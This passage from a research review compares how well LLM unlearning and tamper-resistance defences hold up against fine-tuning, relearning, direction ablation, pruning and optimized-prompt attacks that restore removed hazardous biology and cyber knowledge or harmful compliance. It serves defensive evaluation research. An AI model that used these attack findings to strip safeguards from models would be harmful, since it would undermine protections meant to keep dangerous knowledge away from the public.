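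Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. CRL, a relative of RR, reduced the harm from fine-tuning on innocent data but did almost nothing against malicious attacks.

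A further experiment shows that a defence's success depends on the attack its developers planned for. *TamperBench* tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack limited to 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data. Tuning lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the TAR version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82.

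These tuned defences could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The company can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so it may face something like the weak attack. Nobody can impose such limits on a model whose weights are public.

### Comparing unlearning methods at equal damage

Unlearning methods also damage the model by different amounts, and a search on the attacker's side doesn't solve this problem. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) set a common limit on the damage. They measured how far each model's predictions on 128 ordinary Wikipedia passages had moved from the original model's, and stopped unlearning once the difference, a KL divergence, exceeded 0.01.

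Their own method, RepSelect, uses a distinction from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* between directions in which activations vary a lot and directions in which they vary little. The high-variance directions mostly carry general content, such as common words and broad terms like "virus", while the low-variance ones carry more specific details. Within the weights they analysed, Sondej and colleagues found that a fine-tuning attack made 34% of its change in the 50 most prominent directions. Existing unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of their change there, so the attack and the unlearning altered much the same part of the model.

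RepSelect weakens the prominent directions before it updates the weights. It takes the $k$ most prominent ones, normally 512, and shrinks the part of each activation that lies along them:

$$a_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\; a_i^{\text{old}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the size of the activation along direction $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the prominence of that direction, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest prominence among the $k$. The rest of the activation is unchanged. If a direction is ten times as prominent as the least prominent one, RepSelect keeps a tenth of the activation along it. RepSelect scales the gradients the same way, so only about 6% of its change fell in the top 50 directions.

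The comparison tested RepSelect against five other methods (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) on three models and five targets. Three targets were kinds of knowledge (hazardous biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people), and two were tendencies (condoning animal abuse and flattering the user). The attacker fine-tuned for ten passes on related examples that did not include the test questions, and kept the best result. In all 15 combinations of model and target, the drop in the probability of the unwanted answer that remained after the attack was between 4 and 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best competitor.

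That ratio means different things for different targets. In biology, NPO and RMU hardly lowered the answer probability within the damage limit, so fine-tuning had little unlearning to reverse. RepSelect's lead there mainly shows that it could unlearn more within the same limit. On animal abuse, the competing methods unlearned about as much as RepSelect, but fine-tuning then reversed nearly all of their unlearning, which is better evidence that RepSelect's changes last.

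Even so, RepSelect's remaining effect on animal abuse was a modest 13% reduction in the probability of each token. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer would become about a thousand times less likely. This assumes the same reduction at every token, but a model might continue normally after the first few.

They also built an attack specifically against RepSelect. It filtered its own updates in the same way, so that it worked mainly on the directions RepSelect had changed. The table gives the probability of the unwanted answer:

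| Model and target | Before attack | After ordinary fine-tuning | After the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The adapted attack did worse every time, and Sondej and colleagues found nothing stronger than fine-tuning on related data. That result is encouraging but provisional, because they tuned each defence against the fine-tuning attack in advance, running 30 trials per method to find the unlearning settings that best withstood it. *TamperBench* tuned the attacks as well, and its tuned defences then failed. Nobody has yet published an independent attack on RepSelect like Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR.

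### Longer unlearning and longer attacks

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried a different approach to lasting unlearning, training for longer without ruining the model. Their rejection-based method, JensUn, teaches the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". It uses an unusual loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit and changes the model gently at first.

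Suppose the model initially gives the next word of the refusal a probability $q$. The size of the gradient, which determines how hard training pushes, is

$$2(1-q) \quad\text{for KL divergence,}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q} \quad\text{for Jensen–Shannon.}$$

With $q = 0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. An original model rarely answers "No idea" to a question it can answer, so the KL loss pushes the model hard at the start, when nothing yet pulls it back towards its old behaviour on retained text. Singh and colleagues found that this early push did lasting harm to the quality of the model's answers, while JensUn's gentler start did not.

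After 400 steps of unlearning with JensUn, fine-tuning on unrelated topics or on the retain set recovered little of the forgotten information. Singh and colleagues then gave the attacker part of the forget set and tested the model on the rest, much as Deeb and Roger had done. This attack also recovered little or none of the withheld information.

NPO+SAM did worse than JensUn, although it had resisted a short relearning attack in earlier tests. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data could still restore what NPO+SAM had unlearned. Their models had only three to four billion weights, so it is unclear whether JensUn would keep its lead on larger ones.

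*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a simple formula for the effect of attack length. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of activations along direction $k$, and the attack runs for $T_r$ steps, then the fraction of the unlearning that it reverses along that direction is approximately

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where $c$ is a constant. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps. Taken alone, the formula implies that an edit to a minor direction only delays a patient attacker. The paper adds a separate argument that the attacker's gradients along those directions tend to cancel out, which would make full recovery difficult however long the attack ran. Both arguments rely on a simplified, linear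 model of training.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

The same paper's experiments allow another kind of controlled comparison, between versions of a method that forgot roughly the same amount. They use Deeb and Roger's attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own technique, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang that is closely related to RepSelect, removes them from the gradients. The table shows the cybersecurity results with two base methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers towards right angles with the original outputs.

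| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | After attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 82% |
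| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The first three versions of RMU forgot almost the same amount. Adding MCU made almost no difference to what the attack recovered, and adding CIR helped only a little. For MLP Breaking, the fairest comparison is between the two versions that include MCU, because they started at nearly the same level (26.0% and 25.9%). The attack raised the version without CIR to 52.0% and the version with CIR to 31.6%, so CIR accounts for a gap of about 20 points.

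MCU seems to help mainly in combination with CIR. Attacks recovered the least knowledge from the combined version of MLP Breaking, which also kept nearly all of the model's general ability. These results also give some support to the idea behind RepSelect, since a different group found that weakening the dominant directions in the gradients made unlearning harder to reverse.

However, methods that produce equal forgetting can damage the model by different amounts. On the paper's biology questions, plain RMU and RMU with CIR started within about a point of each other and ended at 49.8% and 47.6%, but MMLU had fallen to 45.5% for plain RMU and only to 63.7% for RMU with CIR. Some of plain RMU's apparent resistance may come from this damage.

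### How much depends on the model?

Most of the comparisons used Llama-3-8B or a close relative. Fan and colleagues repeated part of theirs on Qwen2.5-14B, which comes from a different developer and has nearly twice as many weights. They tested only NPO and RMU. The figures are accuracies on WMDP:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| In-domain relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
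| Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Quantization | 0.36 | 0.29 |

As on Llama, NPO held up better against training on forget-set text, and RMU held up better against training on unrelated text. The gap under unrelated training was very large here. Training on school maths had no effect on RMU's unlearning but raised NPO's accuracy by 24 points, and training on MNLI damaged NPO's unlearning as much as training on the forget set did.

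Damage to the NPO model may explain part of this. It scored 0.72 on MMLU but solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. Almost any coherent training text might help such a damaged model work normally again, and its biology knowledge could return along with its other abilities. Wang and colleagues and the student project found the opposite order under unrelated training, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues got the same order on two different models, so the disagreement probably comes more from how each group carried out the unlearning than from the choice of model.

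The few-shot results of Sondej and colleagues give a clearer case of the model changing the order. Their attacker put five answered questions in the prompt, and the scores are accuracies on WMDP-Bio:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.517 | 0.163 |
| RepSelect | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SimNPO | 0.148 | 0.097 |
| RMU | 0.294 | 0.073 |
| GradDiff | 0.394 | 0.094 |
| UNDIAL | 0.510 | 0.101 |
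| NPO | 0.511 | 0.111 |

RepSelect came first on both models. Among the other methods, SimNPO did best on Llama by a wide margin, and RMU did best on Qwen. NPO had practically no effect on Llama but cut the score by about a third on Qwen. Some of these differences could be luck, since each method had only five tuning trials.

The scores are also oddly low. Guessing on four-option questions should give about 0.25, yet the unmodified Qwen model scored 0.163 and the RepSelect model scored almost zero. If the test used the standard format, both models must often have failed to give a valid answer, and RepSelect's advantage would come partly from invalid answers and not only from missing knowledge.

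*TamperBench* found that even the effect of post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, varied by model family. After attack, post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their raw versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models were usually more harmful. Results from one family are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns large models. Most of the unlearned models in these studies have between one and nine billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. The largest that anyone attacked by fine-tuning were Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights but uses only 2.4 billion for each token.

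*TamperBench* tested larger models, but only for refusal. Greater size did not protect them from LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after the attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The higher scores could mean that large models lose their safeguards more easily, or just that they write more competent answers once the safeguards are gone.

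It is not known whether unlearned knowledge behaves the same way in large models. Large models usually learn from fewer examples, so attacking them could take less training, but they also have more low-variance directions in which a method like RepSelect could make its changes. Isolating the effect of size would require running the same methods and attacks on several sizes of one model family, with the settings tuned separately for each size.

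## When is a higher score after an attack real recovery?

Accuracy can rise after an attack for reasons other than the return of unlearned knowledge, and it can be low for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Most of the comparisons still treat a rise as recovery. There are four main ways to misread these scores, and there is a control for each.

| How a comparison can mislead | Control |
|---|---|
| The attack teaches the model the facts | Test on facts that the attack data can't help anyone guess, and run the same attack on a model that never learned them |
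| The attack repairs a model that unlearning had broken | Report MMLU beside the target score, before and after the attack |
| The model picks more correct letters but can't use the knowledge | Ask for free answers, written without choosing a letter |
| The score is low only because the model can no longer write | Ask for free answers on harmless subjects too |

How strict the test for recovery should be depends on what the result is used for. If a model correctly answers hundreds of varied multiple-choice questions that it failed before the attack, the information is very likely in its weights, even if it can't write a coherent sentence. That is enough to show that unlearning didn't remove the knowledge, but not that the attacked model would help anyone do harm.

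### Did the attack teach the answers?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Zhili Feng and colleagues, June 2025) argued that many attacks put new information into the model, which evaluators then count as recovered. The attack by Deeb and Roger trains the model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others. This avoids the problem only if training on the first group wouldn't also help a model that had learned neither group to answer questions about the second.

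Feng and colleagues checked the same condition for *TOFU*. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each invented author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model that came out before *TOFU* existed, so it can't have known anything about these people. Its accuracy on the held-back questions still rose significantly. Invented authors are apparently less independent than they look, perhaps because a name can hint at a birthplace or because correct answers share a style. (The test is clean only if all ten questions about an author fell on the same side of the split.)

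A never-trained model also measures how large the problem is, so researchers can subtract it:

$$\text{excess recovery} = \text{gain of the unlearned model} - \text{gain of the never-trained model}$$

The control should differ from the unlearned model only in never having been trained on the forget set. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds its control by repeating the original training without the forget set, so the control has the same retained knowledge.

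No such model exists for WMDP-Bio. On that benchmark, Feng and colleagues questioned the prompt attack that Łucki and colleagues had adapted to unlearning. The attack's string has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold about 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that encoding enough answers for 55% accuracy on 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, which would fit in the string. An efficient code would need only about 380 bits, because guessing already gets some of the questions right.

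Although the string has room for the answers, the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits. It seems unlikely that the search could have encoded the answers to more than a thousand others.

Feng and colleagues also tried to show that prompts can inject knowledge. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven questions to optimize a string on it. Adding this string before the questions raised the score of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have injected knowledge, or it may just have helped a weak model use what it already knew. Testing a string optimized on a model that hadn't memorized the test would separate the two explanations.

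The objection does not apply to attacks that use unrelated data. In the student project, training on school maths, which contains no virology, restored most of the RMU model's biology accuracy. Nor does it apply to pruning and quantization, which add no text. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) also recovered a substantial share of unlearned facts with three methods that introduce no additional knowledge. Answers that required several linked facts were often easier to recover than answers that required only one.

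So the central finding that RMU leaves the knowledge in the weights still holds despite the criticism. The exact figures for in-domain relearning are less certain, especially where the attacker trained on hundreds of forget-set excerpts. Feng and colleagues recommend that every study include an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information its attack could have added. However, using unrelated data does not rule out the other three problems.

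### Did the attack repair a broken model?

The clearest example of repair is the student project's GradDiff model, whose MMLU score rose from 24.9% to 54.7% during fine-tuning on school maths. The next table compares it with RMU. Each figure is a model's above-chance accuracy as a share of the original model's, using the 64% MMLU score that Che and colleagues measured for the original.

| Model | General ability, before | General ability, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
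|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 96% | 88% | 6% | 92% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 76% | 3% | 60% |

With RMU, biology performance recovered while general ability fell slightly, so fine-tuning must have removed a block specific to biology. With GradDiff, biology and general ability recovered together. The biology knowledge must still have been in that model's weights too, but its near-chance biology score before the attack wasn't evidence of unlearning, because the model was failing at every subject. Biology also recovered less fully than general ability, so a little targeted forgetting may have survived, although one fine-tuning run can't establish that.

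MMLU can miss damage that is confined to one field. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tests unlearned models on the forget set, harmless text from the same fields, and Wikipedia. One of its measures is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. RMU multiplied a Llama-3.1-8B model's perplexity by about 10,000 on the forget set and by about 100 on the harmless text from the same fields, but left it unchanged on Wikipedia. An attack could restore such a model's performance on ordinary biology, and so raise its WMDP-Bio score, with little effect on its MMLU score, which covers 57 subjects. This is a good reason to report a test of harmless biology alongside MMLU.

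*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also reports attacks on copies of each model saved after every pass through the data. To compare methods from equal starting points, it matches copies that had nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten facts and similar loss on Wikipedia text before the attack.

### Can the model put the answer into words?

Fan and colleagues gave their twelve unlearned models the WMDP questions in two forms. In one, they recorded which option the model selected. In the other, the model wrote its answer freely and a second model judged it. That judge is a natural language inference model, trained to decide whether one text implies another. It takes the written reply as given and decides whether the correct answer follows from it. The entailment score is the fraction of replies for which it does:

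$$\text{ES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{reply}_i \text{ entails correct answer}_i\right]$$

After unlearning, a lower score is supposed to be better. Fan and colleagues put two example answers in each prompt so that a model wouldn't fail merely for using the wrong format. They also repeated the scoring with a larger inference model and with GPT-4o mini. This was a sensible precaution given the judge errors that Gupta and colleagues had run into on *TOFU*. The three judges broadly agreed:

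| Method | Entailment score | 95% interval | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.25 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.21 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.17 |
| RR | 0.18 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.08 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.01 |
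| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, TAR | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 | 0.00 |

NPO and RMU had almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, at 28% and 27%, but their entailment scores were 0.02 and 0.16. NPO's lower entailment score may reflect broken writing more than deeper forgetting, because NPO had suppressed all four option letters alike, whereas RMU had mostly reordered them. On one question, both models wrongly chose D, but when asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a fragment of nonsense and the RMU model wrote a vague sentence that didn't address the question.

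In the paper's example, the original model's written answer begins with an option letter, which suggests that the prompt still listed the options. If so, a fluent model that knew no biology could score about 0.25 by copying an option at random. Only ELM scores clearly above that. The lower scores would then partly measure how often a model failed to give a readable answer, and the gap between NPO and RMU would be weak evidence of which one had kept more biology knowledge.

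Tests that use free-form answers therefore need a control that also uses free-form answers, but on unrelated topics. Fan and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. They found that divergence-based methods lowered scores far more on these tests than on multiple-choice exams. On Qwen2.5-14B, NPO solved none of the maths problems and scored 0.14 on IFEval, compared with 0.45 for RMU. Their entailment scores were 0.28 and 0.34, much closer than on Llama.

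Feng and colleagues found that attacks also look weaker when the model has to do more than pick a letter. The adapted prompt attack brought RMU's score to 53.9% when they counted the most probable letter, but only to 26.3% when they scored the text of the answer. The paper describes the second method inconsistently. If the model was ranking four candidate texts, 26.3% is about chance and the attack achieved almost nothing, but if it was writing freely, 26.3% would show considerable knowledge.

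Fine-tuning similarly brought letter accuracy back to about the original level, but accuracy on answer texts recovered less, particularly for NPO. Relearning also needed fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so an attacker who guesses the format wrong could make a method look stronger than it is.

In another test, Feng and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a short string that would make the model answer correctly. When the model had to write out the answer, the search succeeded less often with RMU than with the original model, but more often with NPO. When the model had to choose among the answer letters, both unlearned models did only slightly worse than the original. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting leakage in several answer formats.

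For questions where direction ablation changed the model's answer, the student project also checked whether the accompanying text supported the correct choice. For comparison, it examined answers that were correct both before and after ablation.

| Answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
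| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers had sound reasoning. The rest may still include real recovery, because the unlearned RMU model contradicted itself just as often on answers that the attack hadn't changed. The original model contradicted itself about 7% of the time. RMU scored 53.9% after ablation, and if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about 29% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Allowing for both self-contradiction and guessing, perhaps most of RMU's recovery was real, but the samples were too small for a precise figure.

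In the extreme case, NPO, ablation raised accuracy by 30 points, but the model still replied to everything with incoherent text. The information was probably in the weights, but an attacker would have got nothing useful out of the model. Longer attacks can do better. Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised entailment scores as well as multiple-choice accuracy, so the models could express at least some of the recovered knowledge.

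### Which measures of forgetting hold up?

*TOFU* studies use at least a dozen measures of forgetting, and they often disagree. *OpenUnlearning* tested twelve of them on small Llama models, 30 trained on facts about the 20 authors to be forgotten, presented in various ways, and 30 trained on similar material without those facts. A measure is "faithful" if it gives higher scores to the models that know the facts. This is reported as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

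They also checked whether a measure's verdict survives an attack, using about 400 unlearned models. They dropped any model that had lost more than 20% of its utility or that the measure didn't judge to be unlearned. The relearning test compares each remaining model with one that never saw the authors, after both train on the forget set:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the never-trained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\; 1\right)$$

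Suppose a measure rises by 0.2 for the never-trained model and by 0.4 for the unlearned one. $R$ is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unlearned model regained the facts faster than the never-trained model learned them, so the measure had missed information that remained in the unlearned model. The quantization test divides the score before 4-bit quantization by the score after it, again with a maximum of 1.

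Lee and colleagues later repeated the exercise on 150 models, with formulas that penalize falls as well as rises. The last column gives their overall scores.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall | Overall, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
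| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Extraction strength performed best of these metrics both times. It measures how little of an answer a model must be given to complete the rest exactly. Exact memorization, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, also did well. Membership inference, which predicts whether a text was in the training data, separated the two groups of models but was unstable under attack in the first study.

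The truth ratio and ROUGE did much worse in the second study, mainly because relearning changed their scores so much. Both are widely used, and *TOFU*'s forget quality is based on the truth ratio. The truth ratio is still very good for measuring whether an unattacked model knows the facts, but it is a poor predictor of whether that result will hold after an attack.

*OpenUnlearning* then ranked eight unlearning methods, giving each 27 tuning trials. It combined scores for forgetting, privacy (resistance to membership inference) and utility in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of the three is low. SimNPO came first with 0.53, RMU second with 0.52 and UNDIAL third with 0.42. NPO scored 0.15 because its privacy score was only 0.06, although its forgetting score (0.52) was higher than SimNPO's (0.32) and its utility was nearly perfect. The tuning didn't try to improve privacy, since that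 requires a model never trained on the data to be forgotten, which developers normally don't have.

GradDiff produced the most forgetting but ranked last, because its behaviour was so unlike that of a model never trained on data about the authors. The developers warn that other ranking schemes give very different orders. None of these scores includes an attack on the methods, since they used relearning and quantization only to test the measures.

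### Can internal measures predict recovery?

Attacks take a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for signs of leftover knowledge inside the model. Their measures are useful only if models with more leftover knowledge are easier to attack.

Lee and colleagues use activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while both process the same text. They give the original model a forget-set question with its answer and replace its activations at one layer with those of a retrained model that never saw the facts. The correct answer becomes less likely, and the size of the drop shows how much of the knowledge that layer carries. They then repeat the procedure with activations from the unlearned model. At each layer, the erased share is

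$$e_\ell = \frac{\text{drop with the unlearned model's activations}}{\text{drop with the retrained model's activations}}$$

limited to between 0 and 1. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers that carry more of the knowledge. Its faithfulness was 0.971 and its robustness 0.932, the best of 20 measures.

Patching can detect knowledge that reading the activations directly misses. In one example, a model was trained to say "I don't know" so that it would unlearn that an author wrote historical fiction. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, but patching gave 0.21, because the original model's later layers could still use activations that the lens couldn't decode. A badly damaged model can also score 1 on patching, so the patching score needs to be reported with a utility score.

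Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train two simple classifiers to tell whether a text belongs to the forget set, one from the original model's activations and one from the unlearned model's. They force the two classifiers to agree, which gives an estimate of the information both models share, and call this residual knowledge. On a Llama model with eight billion weights, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. This method detects whether a model recognizes the forgotten material, which isn't quite the same as whether it knows the facts.

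*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of prediction. Its measure, J-Access, estimates which words the later layers would make likely given an activation in the middle of the network, and checks whether the name of an author the model was meant to forget is among the top ten. It uses only questions on which the model doesn't reveal the name. A score of 0 matches a model never trained on the data to be forgotten, and a score of 1 matches the original model. Of 398 models released by *OpenUnlearning*, 85% scored above 0, and the median was 0.69.

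Song and colleagues then fine-tuned some of these models on a subset of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They ran the same attack on a never-trained model and subtracted its gains from theirs. The table shows how well each measure tracked the outcome of an attack.

| Measure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Residual knowledge | Success of fine-tuning | Correlation 0.60 to 0.71 |
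| Residual knowledge | Success of direction ablation | Correlation 0.45 to 0.56 |
| J-Access | Steps needed to recover | Correlation −0.70 |
| J-Access | Facts recovered beyond the never-trained model | Correlation 0.35 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | Facts recovered, GradDiff and RMU | 70% to 80% with low scores, under 3% with high scores |

Residual knowledge did better than a standard membership-inference test, whose correlations were 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for ablation. But a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation. J-Access predicted how quickly knowledge would return much better than how much would return. Among models that had passed the usual forgetting test, the ones an auditor would worry about, its correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18. It couldn't predict which facts would return. The depth score's result is striking but comes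 from only a handful of configurations.

The measures also disagree about particular methods. Of the five methods Goel and colleagues tested, RMU left the least residual knowledge. It was among the worst by J-Access, with a median of 0.88, compared with zero for NPO. Different models and settings may explain part of the disagreement. But earlier probes had also missed knowledge in RMU models, so a low reading from a classifier is weak evidence that RMU has removed any knowledge.

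Training a model to score well on one of these measures can hide knowledge from that measure and make the model easier to attack. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high J-Access to the unlearning objective. The strongest penalty lowered J-Access from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned under attack rose from 28% to 39%. The depth score barely changed.

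## Do the studies rank the methods in the same order?

The studies agree about a few methods but disagree about most. They agree that TAR resists attack but leaves a poor model, that attacks recover nearly everything ELM removed, and that adding LAT to RMU achieves little. The order of NPO and RMU, the pair that researchers have compared most often, changes from study to study. Two groups fine-tuned on the same school maths problems and got opposite results.

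### NPO against RMU

The next table shows the head-to-head results. WMDP scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after each attack, and TOFU scores are the percentage of forgotten questions whose answers leaked.

| Study | Base model | Attack | NPO | RMU | Gave up less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 29.5 → 47.4 | 29.9 → 62.4 | NPO |
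| | | Direction ablation | 29.5 → 45.1 | 29.9 → 64.7 | NPO |
| | | Adapted GCG | 29.5 → 46.0 | 29.9 → 53.9 | NPO |
| | | Pruning | 29.5 → 40.4 | 29.9 → 54.0 | NPO |
| | | Logit lens | 29.5 → 38.6 | 29.9 → 31.8 | RMU |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | In-domain relearning | 36 → 69 | 32 → 79 | NPO |
| | | Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 36 → 60 | 32 → 32 | RMU |
| | | Fine-tuning on MNLI | 36 → 70 | 32 → 35 | RMU |
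| | | Fine-tuning on SST-2 | 36 → 53 | 32 → 36 | RMU |
| | | Quantization | 36 → 36 | 32 → 29 | No recovery from either |
| Wang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | In-domain relearning | 48 → 63 | 32 → 64 | No clear difference |
| | | Six unrelated tasks, average | 48 → 53 | 32 → 58 | NPO |
| Student project | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 26.8 → 49.3 | 28.1 → 69.5 | NPO |
| | | Direction ablation | 26.6 → 56.4 | 28.0 → 53.9 | No clear difference |
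| Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.1-8B | In-domain relearning | 52.9 → 69.4 | 32.9 → 69.4 | No difference |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, TOFU | Eight prompt styles, average | 72.8 | 84.3 | NPO |
| Rybak and colleagues | TOFU model | Prompt search | 4.8 → 36.3 | 0.3 → 16.5 | RMU |

Attacks recovered less from the NPO model in eight of the seventeen rows and less from the RMU model in five. This count means little, because the rows cover only seven pairs of models, and five rows test the same pair. Several of the NPO models, including those built on Qwen and those in the student project, were also badly damaged before any attack.

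Three of the studies used an NPO model that had kept about 90% or more of the original's MMLU score. All three fine-tuned on forget-set text, with different amounts of training:

| Study | Training on forget-set text | NPO, recovered share | RMU, recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 5 examples | 51% | 94% |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 examples, one pass | 94% | 100% |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | 50 documents, five passes | 98% | 99% |

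NPO's lead almost disappears once the attacker trains on a few dozen texts. This comparison uses different NPO models built on two base models, so the models vary as well as the amount of training. But NPO's lead also shrank within the first study, from 15 points after five hazardous examples to 9 after ten harmless ones, and it vanished after a thousand. NPO seems to slow down an attacker who has very little data, and there is no good evidence that it does more.

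### Why did the same maths problems give opposite results?

On GSM8K, RMU was much more robust than NPO in Fan and colleagues' Qwen experiment, but much less robust in the student project. Wang and colleagues' results agree with the student project's.

| | Fan and colleagues | Student project | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
| WMDP accuracy before attack (NPO, RMU) | 36%, 32% | 26.8%, 28.1% | 48%, 32% |
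| Length of GSM8K training | 250 steps of 32 examples | Left to the project's code | Until maths accuracy matched that of the fine-tuned original |
| More resistant | RMU | NPO | NPO |

The base model can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues got the same order on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the student project used. Unlearning strength and damage from NPO don't explain the conflict between those two studies either. In both, NPO and RMU started within four points of each other, and NPO caused severe damage.

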